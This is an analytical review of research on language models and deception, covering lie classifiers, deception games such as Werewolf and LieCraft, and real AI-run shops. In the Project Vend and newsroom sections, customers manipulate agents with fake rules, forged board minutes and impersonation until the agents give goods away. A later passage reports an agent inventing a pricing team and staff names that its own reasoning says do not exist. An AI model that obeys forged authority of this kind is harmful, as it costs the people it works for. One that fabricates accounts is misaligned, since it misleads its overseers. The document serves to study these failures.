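Another possible explanation is that people put less force into anything insincere, which would make fake praise less warm and fake criticism less harsh even if no hidden feeling came through. Both explanations predict the same order of warmth. Asking people to fake praise for someone they dislike and for someone they feel neutral about would help distinguish the explanations. If hidden feelings matter, praise for the disliked person should sound cooler than praise for the neutral one.

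### Rewriting truths and lies

Researchers can also study a language model's knowledge of deception by asking it to imitate an honest or a dishonest writer. Pfründer and colleagues had people and Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, rewrite statements to change the verdict of the classifier trained on recalled and imagined stories. Both had up to ten attempts per statement, received the classifier's verdict after each one, and had to keep the meaning and approximate length. The study used only statements that the classifier had classified correctly and with high confidence.

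Removing attempts that broke the rules left 223 sequences of rewrites by people and 278 by Llama. The table shows how often the verdict changed.

| Goal | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie read as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a truth read as a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

People were about equally good at both. They changed their wording in opposite directions for the two goals, mostly as theories of deception predict. Llama made larger changes, but its changes made the text look more truthful whichever goal it had. Pfründer and colleagues infer that Llama has no working model of how deceptive text differs from honest text. They suggest that training models to be helpful and honest may be one cause, and compare the result with models' bias toward judging statements to be true.

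To test whether rewriting alone could explain Llama's success with lies, the researchers also asked it to paraphrase statements using a prompt that didn't mention deception. After one attempt, 35.4% of the lies were classified as true, compared with 53.8% under the original instructions. Rewriting alone therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the first-attempt success, and the instruction to sound truthful adds 18 percentage points. With either prompt, at most 0.8% of truths were classified as lies after one attempt.

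This is good evidence that Llama 3.3 could not produce what this classifier treats as deceptive wording, even with feedback. It is weaker evidence about whether language models understand deception, because a model might understand why Ruth lied to Tom and still be unable to imitate the style of a particular set of invented stories. The classifier's "lies" are also not really lies, since their writers made up stories from short summaries of other people's experiences and were not trying to fool anyone.

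The result also depends on the model. Pfründer and colleagues chose Llama because it did best overall among three candidates, but Qwen 3 lowered the classifier's confidence on truths by an average of 17 points, compared with about 10 for Llama and Gemma 4. None of the three was a reasoning model, and a stronger model might use the feedback better, as the human participants did.

The control result may matter more than the deliberate attacks to anyone who wants to use a classifier, because many people now ask a chatbot to polish what they write. If one plain paraphrase can change the verdict on a third of the lies a classifier had detected with high confidence, its accuracy on unedited statements is a poor guide to its accuracy on everyday text.

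### What happens on a different kind of lie

The same classifier is a clear example of how badly this kind of training can transfer. Before the rewriting experiment, Pfründer and colleagues tried it on four other collections:

| Test material | Accuracy | Chance of rating a lie as more suspicious than a truth |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back stories from the training collection | 78% | 86% |
| Court testimony | 59% | 61% |
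| Hotel reviews | 57% | 61% |
| Statements about plans | 56% | 58% |
| Opinions | 51% | 55% |

On the opinions, it called nearly everything a lie, including 92% of the truths. A badly placed threshold is only part of the problem, because the last column, which doesn't depend on the threshold, also falls close to 50%. Three other models fine-tuned on the same stories did no better overall.

These drops of about 20 points or more are much larger than the average drop of 4.7 points that Loconte and colleagues found when models were tested on a different dataset. Their average may include many easier shifts, such as from one set of fake reviews to another. It also compares models across studies, while the table shows results for a single classifier. The table is a better indication of how far performance could fall on a new kind of lie.

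Training on several collections does not reliably make a classifier accurate on a new one. Papantoniou, Papadakos and colleagues (2021), in *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension*, trained classifiers on all but one of their American collections and tested them on the one left out. On one collection, a classifier that used only linguistic cues was 33% accurate because it labelled every text truthful, and only a third of them were. Accuracy was slightly better when classifiers trained partly on reviews were tested on other reviews.

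Cues can even reverse between cultures. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research in which liars from individualistic cultures used "I" and "me" less often than honest speakers, while liars from collectivistic cultures used them more often. People speaking a second language may give shorter, simpler accounts, which a classifier could mistake for lies.

### One model for all deception datasets

Loconte and colleagues propose a larger version of the same approach, in which researchers would combine the available deception datasets into one multilingual corpus and fine-tune a language model on all of it. Others could then adapt this general "foundation model of deception" to particular tasks. They hope it would learn cues that hold across languages, topics and kinds of lie. *UNIDECOR* (2023), by Velutharambath and Klinger, already did part of this work by putting deception datasets into a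 common collection for testing across them.

The best argument for the proposal is that a large model can take context into account. In MU3D, coolness is a sign of lying in praise and a sign of honesty in criticism. A simple regression trained on both kinds of statement works less well because it gives coolness a single fixed weight. A language model could learn both rules and when to apply each. Similarly, it might learn that "I" means different things in different cultures. So the failure of simpler classifiers doesn't show that a larger model trained on more varied data would fail.

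But learning when to apply known rules is different from working out a new one. A model trained only on praise would have no examples showing that the sign reverses in criticism. It might work this out if it had a general understanding of why people lie and what they try to hide, but it would learn that indirectly at best from labels of only "true" or "false".

The available data are another obstacle. Borgese and colleagues found that few public collections let researchers check every statement. Of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed, about 42% concern fake reviews, 82% use English data, and only five focus on lies embedded in otherwise true accounts. A model trained on all the collections together could learn to recognise which one a statement came from and use that collection's quirks to classify it. This would raise its average accuracy without teaching it much about lying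 in general.

Loconte and colleagues say that the model's main value would be as a shared starting point for further fine-tuning. This is realistic, because a model trained on many kinds of deceptive text might need fewer new examples for each task. Showing that a model has learned general cues to deception would take a harder test. Researchers would have to leave a whole kind of lie, such as false alibis, out of training, freeze the model, and then test it on newly collected statements whose truth they can verify. Balanced accuracy well above 50% on several such tests would be strong evidence that the cues transfer to new kinds of lies.

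## Role-play and games in which models must act on what they infer

In a written test, the story stays the same whatever the model answers. In a conversation, the other person's reply depends on what the model has just said, so the model must choose its words as well as interpret the other person's. For example, if Ruth wants to return a scarf Tom gave her and asks whether he kept the receipt, he will guess why, but if she asks where he found something so unusual, she may learn the name of the shop without hurting him. The other person may also have a private goal or be lying. Researchers test whether models can handle these situations by giving them a part in a role-play or a game.

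### A phone sale in SOTOPIA

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is an environment in which two characters talk and each has a private goal. It has 90 scenarios and 40 characters, each with a personality, a job and a secret. Friends can see everything in each other's profiles except the secrets, while strangers see nothing. On each turn a player can speak, gesture, take a physical action, do nothing or leave. An episode lasts at most 20 turns.

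In one episode, Zane is asking $650 for a new Samsung phone that Giselle wants to buy. Zane's private target is $610 and Giselle's is $454. Each gets a bonus for beating their target and a penalty for missing it by a lot. A person playing Giselle points out that a shop would charge about the same and include a warranty. Zane comes down to $620 but reveals that this is slightly above his target. Giselle then offers $400, arguing that a buyer can't be sure the phone is new. When GPT-4 played the buyer, it sometimes opened with its full target of $454, so further haggling could only push the price above it.

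After the episode, a model judge scores both characters on seven dimensions. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and compared its scores with human ratings of 200 episodes. The last column shows how closely GPT-4's scores agreed with the human ratings when models played the characters.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge assesses | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | Whether the character achieved the private goal | 0.71 |
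| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What the character gained or lost | 0.62 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship improved or suffered | 0.56 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the character acted naturally and in character | 0.45 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether the character learned something new and important | 0.33 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether the character broke norms or laws | 0.33 |
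| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether the character gave away a secret | 0.22 |

The overall score is the plain average of the seven scores, so it can range from about −4.3 to 5.7. GPT-4 judged goals reasonably well but secrets poorly. It also rated generously, giving Llama 2's characters an average of 8.1 for believability, compared with 4.3 from people, who rated only a sample of the episodes.

Zhou and colleagues then had people play the 20 hardest tasks. GPT-4 scored 4.9 for goal completion when it played with people, and the people who played with it scored 6.0. Human raters found a slightly larger gap. The researchers picked these tasks because they were difficult for GPT-4, so the gap would probably be smaller on typical tasks. GPT-4 is also now an old model.

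Two other findings are more likely to hold for newer models. Llama 2 matched or beat GPT-3.5 on several written language tests but scored lower on every SOTOPIA dimension. Models also did worse with weak partners, so a SOTOPIA score partly reflects the partner. When two characters had to find a mutual friend, for example, GPT-4 failed because Llama 2 kept ignoring its questions. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) later used the environment for training, and *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) linked its episodes into longer histories.

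### Creating a belief without talking

In the tasks in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, the model must make a character hold a particular belief, rather than infer what the character believes as in the Sally-Anne test. For example, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria, believing that the laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The model must bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and only then move the laptop to reception.

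Of the 600 tasks, 440 involved a false belief. The models also answered questions about a finished story with the same structure as each task, and passed only if they answered every question correctly. These are the results for the false-belief tasks:

| | Answered all the questions | Created the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
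| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| People | – | 55% |

Three of the four models understood most of the stories but could bring about the same situations less than half the time. Part of the difficulty is ordinary planning, because each move can undo an earlier one. GPT-5 did about equally well on both versions, but not on the same tasks. It completed 74 tasks after failing the matching questions, so its written answers were a poor predictor of which tasks it could complete.

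GPT-5's lead over people may be due as much to the format as to social understanding. The 40 participants were online workers using an unfamiliar click-and-drag screen. People also did unexpectedly badly in a pilot study that gave them text similar to what the models received. In addition, the characters go wherever the model sends them, while a real person might wonder why someone wanted them out of the room.

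### Games that reveal who lied

In Werewolf, also called Mafia, a few players are secretly werewolves. They kill someone each night, and during the day the survivors discuss who the werewolves are and vote to expel a suspect. The werewolves know one another, but ordinary villagers know only their own role. The program running the game records every player's role, so if a werewolf claims to be the doctor, researchers can be sure that the claim is false and that the speaker knows it. They can't be as sure that "I don't trust Emma" is a lie, because the speaker may mean it.

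*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) had models play 100 games, each with two werewolves, four villagers, a doctor, and a seer who can check one player's role each night. After every public statement, the speaker privately reported whether the statement was deceptive, and the other players judged it. The researchers scored those judgements against the speaker's own report, which is weaker ground truth than the players' roles.

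The speakers' reports are hard to interpret. Werewolves called 76% of their statements deceptive (56 of 74), but villagers, who had no role to hide, called 71% of theirs deceptive (107 of 150). The villagers seem to have counted caution and incomplete answers as deception. The paper doesn't establish how often werewolves lied, because it also gives a much lower rate for them, 31% of their turns.

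The results for detection are clearer. The players' judgements were 52% accurate. When they called a statement deceptive, the speaker had also labelled it deceptive about 72% of the time. But speakers had labelled around 70% of all statements deceptive, so random accusations would have been right almost as often. The chance that a player found a deceptive statement more suspicious than an honest one was 55–58%. That corresponds to a d′ of 0.2 to 0.3, about the same as for the average person judging a stranger. Players flagged 51% of the statements that speakers had labelled honest, but only 40% of the complete fabrications.

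Average suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% to 62% during a game, while suspicion of villagers stayed near 45%. Votes, deaths and the seer's discoveries may have helped players identify the werewolves even though they couldn't judge individual statements.

*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) lets models choose whether to deceive. Before each mission, five players secretly become cooperators or defectors. They pass around a hand of cards, and each secretly plays one that may help or harm the mission. Even five cooperators who play well still play three harmful cards in about 9% of missions, so a defector can blame bad luck. After discussing what happened, the cooperators can accuse someone.

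Twelve models played more than 1,000 games. Defectors' sabotage succeeded roughly 20–45% of the time, depending on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most successful, although it rarely chose to defect.

Olson and colleagues scored detection by giving more points for accusations that were harder to get right. With one defector among the four other players, a correct accusation earns 4 points, a false one loses 1.25 and declining to accuse earns 0.5, so a random guess averages about 0.06. Across all games, the models averaged about 1.1 to 1.7, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest. A player who ignored the evidence could not average more than 1, so every model had some ability to identify defectors. But the cards also provide clues, so the score doesn't measure how well models recognise lies from words alone.

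Successful defectors rarely told outright lies. GPT-4o sorted each model's deceptive remarks into types, and false statements never made up more than 9% of them. Most of the other remarks steered the discussion or shifted blame. *Lies We Can See* (2026) summarises research showing that models also tend to equivocate in the video game Among Us. This limits what researchers can learn from knowing the players' roles, because a program can check a claim to be the doctor but not a vague hint that someone else seems nervous.

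Niklas Bauer and colleagues' ParliamentBench (2026) uses the board game Secret Hitler, in which a hidden fascist minority tries to pass its policies. A president draws three policy cards, secretly discards one and passes the other two to a chancellor, who enacts one. If the chancellor enacts a fascist policy, both can claim they had no choice, and the other players can't be sure who is lying without seeing the cards. In a separate experiment with this game, models played especially badly as fascists and often revealed hidden information by accident. Neither an external memory nor step-by-step reasoning reliably helped.

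### Models watching people play

Models' lies in these games may not resemble people's lies, so MIDA, the benchmark in *Can MLLMs Read the Room?*, uses recordings of people playing One Night Ultimate Werewolf. It has 2,360 remarks, some from games between novices and others from more experienced players on YouTube. A model must label each remark true, false or neutral, given the rules, the conversation so far and, in some tests, images or sound. Questions and suggestions count as neutral because they make no checkable claim.

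The labels depend on what the speaker knew. A player called the Robber can swap cards at night, so the victim may sincerely claim a role that is no longer theirs. Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the labels using the rules and a record of the night's events, and people agreed with 96.6% of the labels in a sample.

The benchmark covers 12 models, most of them small or from 2024 and 2025. These are some of the results for the novice games:

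| Model | Accuracy on all remarks | Accuracy on true and false remarks | F1 for lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 28% | 0.30 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 72% | 5% | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 mini | 70% | 10% | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 26% | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 66% | 39% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 69% | 0.00 |

The first column looks good mainly because most remarks are neutral and the models chose that label too often. Llama 3 8B caught no lies, as its F1 of zero shows, although it looks best in the second column. GPT-4o was the best at finding lies, but it still missed many or made many false accusations.

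Context affected GPT-4o mini's accuracy more than video frames did. Without the earlier conversation, its accuracy on true and false remarks fell from 39% to 13%. Adding one video frame changed accuracy by less than a percentage point, and adding three lowered it by four points. This fits Levine's advice to rely on context rather than demeanour.

The researchers also tried two additions. In the first, the model had to describe the speaker's face, body or voice, then infer the speaker's intentions, and only then label the remark. GPT-4o mini labeled more remarks correctly overall this way, but its accuracy on true and false remarks fell by 2 to 7 points. The second was a memory board, on which the model noted what each player had done, seen and heard. It raised accuracy on true and false remarks by 2.3 points for both GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-VL. The published percentages imply that the novice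 games contained only 127 such remarks, so each model gained three correct answers. The memory board is a sensible idea, but the improvement could easily be chance.

### Whether models deceive better than they detect

Researchers often conclude from such games that models are better at deceiving than at detecting deception. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that deception also improves faster than detection as models develop. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier findings that reasoning models often excel at deception but lag at detecting it. In *Hoodwinked*, O'Gara (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play a murder game. The more advanced model was the better killer in 18 of 24 comparisons, apparently because it argued more persuasively.

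These findings show that models can mislead one another, but they don't put lying and lie detection on a common scale. A werewolf's win rate and a villager's accuracy measure different things. When copies of one model play each other, every successful lie is also a failure of detection, so researchers could describe the same result as skilled lying or poor detection. People correctly judge whether a stranger is lying only 54% of the time, so WOLF's 52% doesn't reveal a weakness specific to models.

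Olson and colleagues found that, across their 12 models, better accusers also tended to be better saboteurs. If the two abilities had developed separately, the best deceivers would often have been poor detectors. General ability could explain the link, since a model that follows the rules and remembers the cards has an advantage in both roles. But in *Carrot-Parsnip*, a simpler game in which four players look for one impostor, better detectors were not necessarily better deceivers.

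*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) separates the roles more cleanly, using the game Mini-Mafia. After the first night, three players remain: a mafioso, a detective who knows who the mafioso is, and a villager who must decide which of them to believe. Changing the model in one role while keeping the other two fixed gives separate scores for lying, detecting lies and revealing the truth convincingly. Claude Sonnet 4 was the worst at detecting lies, behind much smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B, so general ability doesn't guarantee better detection.

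Even separate scores for lying and detection only rank models against one another. A model could come third at lying and eighth at detection simply because its rivals are better detectors. To show that it lies better than it detects lies, researchers would still need to have people play both roles against the same opponents. The games do show that models judge individual statements poorly and are somewhat better at identifying a hidden opponent over a whole game.

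### How much a win reveals

A model can win without social insight. In WOLF, werewolves won 70 games, villagers won 10, and 20 had no winner. If everyone voted at random each day and the doctor never saved anyone, two werewolves in a game of eight players would win about 77% of the time. The 70 wins are therefore weak evidence of skilful lying.

Reading other players well doesn't guarantee a win either. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate accuser in LieCraft but ranked 11th of 12 models overall, probably in part because it chose to defect about 80% of the time and wasn't especially good at it. In Fu's *Who's the Impostor?*, nine models played 90,720 games in which one of four players had a different secret word. A player's position in the network of votes best predicted its influence. Detection accuracy correlated with results at 0.61, but with only nine models that could be chance.

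*MINDGAMES* (2026) shows how opponents' mistakes can distort a ranking. This live arena hosted a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, where 76 teams submitted 944 agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose their moves. They played four games:

| Game | Players | What an agent must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 2 | How an opponent will divide troops between battlefields |
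| Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | Whether others will keep their promises to cooperate |
| Codenames | 4 | How a teammate will interpret a one-word clue |
| Secret Mafia | 6 | Who is lying about their role |

The arena rated agents by their results, adjusted for the strength of their opponents. The rankings were fairly easy to interpret in Colonel Blotto and the Prisoner's Dilemma. But in Secret Mafia, the game most relevant to lie detection, a few agents made so many invalid moves that others could rise in the ranking by avoiding errors. The best agents also often relied on structure their developers had added around the model, so a high rank may reflect good engineering more than the model's own understanding.

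Another objection is that everyone in a game expects lies. Game designers call this the "magic circle", where the usual social rules don't apply. A villager in Werewolf knows that somebody is lying and only has to find out who, whereas Tom has no such warning when Ruth thanks him for the scarf. A model that learned from Werewolf to be suspicious might accuse honest people, as Gemini did in the cheating interviews.

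Olson and colleagues tried to address this by giving LieCraft ten themes, including hospital care, policing and parenting, with the same underlying rules. The theme had a large effect on some models. Qwen2.5 chose to cooperate only 12% of the time in the fantasy version, but 71–96% in the others. This supports the worry that a playful setting changes behaviour, and is a good reason to use realistic themes. But a model that receives rules, cards and points can still detect that it is playing a game.

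Playing against other models is also a problem, because a tactic may exploit a quirk that people don't share. In Mini-Mafia, players named Bob did about two percentage points better than those named Diana, and detectives gained about seven points by speaking last. Model judges can also miss the same things as the players. GPT-4 both played in SOTOPIA and judged it, and its judgments agreed least with people's on whether a character had given away a secret. Such a judge might miss a mistake like Zane's slip about his target price.

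Defenders of games reply that written tests miss too much. The MINDGAMES organisers argue that only interaction shows whether a model can revise its beliefs about others while they adapt to it. New games such as LieCraft also make it harder for models to copy strategies from online guides. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* defends artificial tasks, arguing that so much happens at once in realistic ones that researchers can't tell which ability produced a success. It proposes starting with simple, controlled tasks and gradually adding complications, such as characters who don't do as they are told.

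This evidence supports using games to find specific weaknesses. If a model describes Olivia's beliefs correctly but moves the laptop while she is watching, researchers know that it failed to act on what it inferred. The evidence gives less support for treating a high rank as a sign of social skill in ordinary life, where people have their own reasons for talking and aren't told in advance that someone is deceiving them.

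## What deployed systems show

Since 2025, AI agents have run several small shops with real money, and many of their customers have tried to trick them. Unlike Werewolf players, who know that someone is lying, these agents have to serve both honest customers and cheats without knowing whether anyone is lying.

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, covers about a month in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the first shop, a small fridge with an iPad for payments in the company's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, mostly Anthropic employees, on the messaging service Slack. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the fridge.

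Claudius lost money. It handed out discount codes, lowered prices it had already quoted and gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. Its steepest loss came from buying metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when almost all customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

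These customers could usually get what they wanted by asking, without needing to lie. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too quick to grant requests. Claudius did refuse requests for sensitive items and for instructions to make harmful substances. Some of its mistakes had nothing to do with pressure. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

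### Claims of authority

Customers who claimed to speak for somebody important got more from the agents. Anthropic's December 2025 report on the second phase of *Project Vend* describes a vote to name a new agent that would act as Claudius's boss. One employee said their whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. After someone proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir, a human employee, was now the chief executive, and the project's overseers had to step in.

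Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, recalled the same vote in *Reality*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview. Petersson said another voter claimed Tim Cook had assured him that every Apple employee supported his suggestion. Claudius credited the suggestion with 164,000 votes.

In November 2025, journalists at The Wall Street Journal began a three-week trial of both versions of the shop, described in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025, republished by To Vima). The first version, again using Claude Sonnet 3.7, kept to its rules while only a few colleagues could message it, but followed them less strictly after nearly 70 journalists gained access. One reporter, Katherine Long, spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it eventually declared a free-for-all.

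A colleague then told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and had to stop charging. The rule was fake, but Claudius cut every price to zero. Around the same time, it bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt, though the newsroom returned the PlayStation.

The second version used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had a boss agent called Seymour Cash. It ended the giveaway and, for a while, refused price cuts and special requests. Long came back with a forged document in which the shop's mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the staff, and with minutes of an invented board meeting that suspended Seymour's powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed these on, and after the two agents discussed them, Seymour gave in and everything became free again.

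### Missing a lie or going along with it

When a model accepts a false claim, it may have missed the deception, noticed it and complied anyway, or had no way to check. The first problem requires better social understanding, the second requires firmer priorities, and the third requires more information.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven vending machines and more than 500 users, gives the clearest case of an agent lacking the information it needed to detect a lie. Someone copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The software showed only users' names, so the agent had no reliable way to tell the impostor from the employee. The $5 price should still have raised doubts, whoever suggested it. No order went through, because a person had to approve the final purchase.

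The other cases are harder to classify:

| False claim | What the agent did | How it could have checked | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Andon Labs employee is asking | Agreed to sell MacBooks for $5 | Not possible from the name alone | Lacked a way to check |
| Every Apple employee backs one name | Added 164,000 votes | The claim was absurd on its face | Missed it or played along |
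| A whole department voted for "Big Dawg" | Accepted the result | Ask the voters on Slack | Missed it |
| A company rule requires free goods | Set all prices to zero | Ask whoever was in charge | Missed it or complied |
| A board has suspended paid sales | Gave everything away | Ask Anthropic or Andon Labs | Missed it or complied |
| A customer has $1 million to spend on algorithms | Drafted an email to MIT offering to license some | Ask for a deposit | Missed it |

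The last column is uncertain because the reports mostly print what the agents wrote to customers, without their reasoning. An agent that replied with a cheerful "yes" may have been deceived, or it may have doubted the customer but agreed because it was trained to please people. In the fake-rule case, an agent could have been sceptical without knowing whether the rule existed, because disclosing someone's identity has no obvious connection with the price of crisps and the person demanding free goods was a customer.

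One exchange does include a written judgement of the customer. During a "happy hour", an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer called Ben ordered 1,000 of these credits, saying he wanted to help the business grow. The agent agreed to give him $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 from that credit. Andon Labs counts this as a $49,000 loss, though the agent later cancelled happy-hour orders after a question about the promotion's finances.

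Ben stated his terms openly, so the agent had to work out what he wanted rather than detect a false price or quantity. It rated his trustworthiness 10 out of 10 throughout the exchange, which suggests that it missed his motive. But the agent gave these ratings only because a customer had asked for them, and an agent that tries to please people might rate everyone highly.

Models can also write things that their own reasoning contradicts. When Petersson asked another agent, running on the small open model gpt-oss-20b, who set its prices, it described a pricing team that didn't exist. When he asked for names, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it had no actual names, then invented four. Here the agent was the one deceiving, but the example shows that a model's reply may not reveal what it has noticed. A record of Seymour's reasoning about the forged board minutes would help to explain why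 it gave in.

Andon Labs also found that agents resisted exploitative requests better when reminded of their profit goal and told to consider whether a plan was feasible. These reminders added no facts about the customer, so the agents often already had enough information to refuse. Similarly, GPT-5 could judge a character's behaviour in SimpleToM once the prompt restated what the character knew. Agents that complied may have noticed the trick and ignored it, or never considered that there might be one.

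Developers could separate these possibilities by recording an agent's estimate of how likely each claim is to be true before it replies. A high estimate for a lie would mean that the agent had missed it, and a low one followed by compliance would mean that the agent had noticed it. But asking for an estimate raises the possibility of deception, which changed some models' judgements in the lie-judging experiments, so researchers would need to compare agents that were asked with agents that weren't.

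Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the newsroom may also have collapsed because instructions and conversation filled the model's context until it lost track of its goals. If so, the agent's memory problems came before its misjudgements of people.

### Better judgement or better procedure

The office shop did much better in its second phase, with few weeks of negative profit margin. Anthropic had upgraded the model from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, but it had also changed the instructions and tools of the agent, Claudius. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and collect payment before placing an order. When someone requested a new product, it had to research the price and delivery time before giving a quote. Anthropic lists these required checks among the most effective changes.

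Checks like these reduce the need to detect lies. If a customer falsely promises to pay later, a shop that collects the money first is safe even if the shopkeeper believes the promise. Showing the agent what each item cost also helps it avoid selling at a loss. The improvement in profit is therefore weak evidence that the newer models understood customers better. Anthropic also says its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have helped even an unchanged model.

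Adding a boss agent, Seymour Cash, achieved less. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so some of the generosity just took another form. Seymour ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and a second opinion is of limited use if both agents have the same weakness. Backlund told Latent Space that Seymour would start out strict, hear about a customer's difficult situation and agree to an exception.

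The newsroom trial compared two versions in one place, but it doesn't isolate the newer model's contribution either, because version two also had a boss and the journalists had already had a week's practice. Version two resisted ordinary requests for a while, then gave in to an elaborate forgery. Version one had fallen for a bare assertion, so this may be progress, but both versions ended up charging nothing.

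By mid-2026, Andon Labs' founders were more positive. Backlund said that Claudius, now running on the latest Sonnet model, was better at not setting prices too low, so it needed a strict boss less. Petersson said in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that he didn't think humans could run the office shop much better. Neither remark includes figures on how often the agent still believes false claims.

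Lichtenberg also describes a trial in which about 25 journalists at Fortune asked an Andon Labs agent, Vendo, to obtain supplies for a conference. One editor used Claude to forge a letter from the conference hotel that named senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat a request as officially approved. Vendo rejected it, a better result than with the forged minutes, but it may not have detected the forgery. Vendo was also refusing firearms and marijuana, and Petersson's comment on the rejection was about illegal goods. An agent with a firm rule against such goods would refuse them even if it believed the letter. A forged request for something harmless, such as 200 free umbrellas, would better test whether it could spot the forgery.

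In a simulation, researchers can isolate the model's contribution to performance by giving every model the same tools. In Andon Labs' simulated vending business, GPT-5.1 did worse than Claude 4.6, mostly because it trusted its suppliers too much, according to Futurism. Nobody has published an equally controlled comparison with real customers.

Profit is a poor measure of social judgement because an agent can lose money without misjudging anyone. A Gemini agent running a Stockholm café spent more than $16,000 while taking $5,700 in sales. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that its purchases included 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. No customer tricked it into buying them, and an Andon Labs employee blamed its limited memory.

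Unlike participants in written tests and games, customers at the real shops had their own reasons to pressure the AI, could keep trying for hours and invented tricks that the developers hadn't foreseen. Andon Labs usually saw several attempts a day at each location. But these customers were mostly technology workers and journalists who enjoyed breaking the system, and some had permission to do so. A fraudster might be more careful and would have more to gain, while most ordinary customers would be honest.

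The reports also describe memorable failures without counting the other cases. To calculate balanced accuracy, researchers would need to know how many false claims the agents rejected and how many true ones they doubted. Claudius doubted at least one true claim. It had imagined a conversation with a "Sarah" at Andon Labs, and when a real employee explained that no such person existed, it threatened to find another restocking service. In other cases, the reports don't establish whether a claim was true. An employee told Claudius that several people had taken items without paying, and it offered that employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour. Anthropic doesn't say whether the thefts happened.

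### Emotional conversations

Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) used automated analysis to find emotional and personal conversations, which made up 2.9% of the millions of chats it examined. Claude resisted what users said or asked for in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations, and users' language tended to become slightly more positive by the end.

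This analysis measures what people wrote, which may differ from what they felt. Suppose Ruth tells a chatbot about the scarf and it wrongly concludes that she feels guilty. She may reply "Thanks, that helps" just to end the conversation, and the analysis would record a friendly exchange. Even if her mood did improve, it might have been from writing the problem down rather than from the chatbot's reply.

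A larger sample or a better model for analysing transcripts wouldn't solve this. The analysing model reads the same words as the chatbot, so if Ruth hides her annoyance in what she writes, both may wrongly conclude that she isn't annoyed. Correcting that error takes information from outside the transcript, such as the participants' own reports in AttuneBench.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab collected some information from outside the conversations themselves. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues combined automated analysis of ChatGPT conversations with user surveys and a four-week experiment on nearly 1,000 people. The experiment randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voice styles, and to have different kinds of conversation. Participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, time spent with other people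 and emotional dependence on the chatbot.

People who used ChatGPT more tended to report more loneliness and dependence. But participants chose how long to use it, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. The study assigned voice and conversation type at random, so it gives better evidence about their effects.

Neither result shows how well ChatGPT understood anyone. A chatbot could misread Ruth and still make her feel less lonely, or recognise her disappointment and leave her feeling worse. To test its understanding, researchers could have the model record its guess about what a user feels, then ask the user how they feel before showing them the guess. They would need to sample conversations at random, including ones the user abandoned, because the people who stay to answer may be the ones who felt understood.

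## Training models on social questions with known answers

Several groups have used reinforcement learning to train models on social questions with known answers, such as where Sally will look for a marble that was moved while she was away. A program can mark thousands of attempts at these questions, whereas a chatbot's guess about a real user's feelings is hard to mark because only the user knows the answer. The training raised scores on the kinds of question it used, but the groups disagree on whether it helps with other social questions.

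### How a right answer changes the model

The model reads a story and a question and writes several responses, each with some reasoning and a final answer. A program compares each answer with the key and gives the response a reward. Most of the experiments below then use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares the responses to the same question with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

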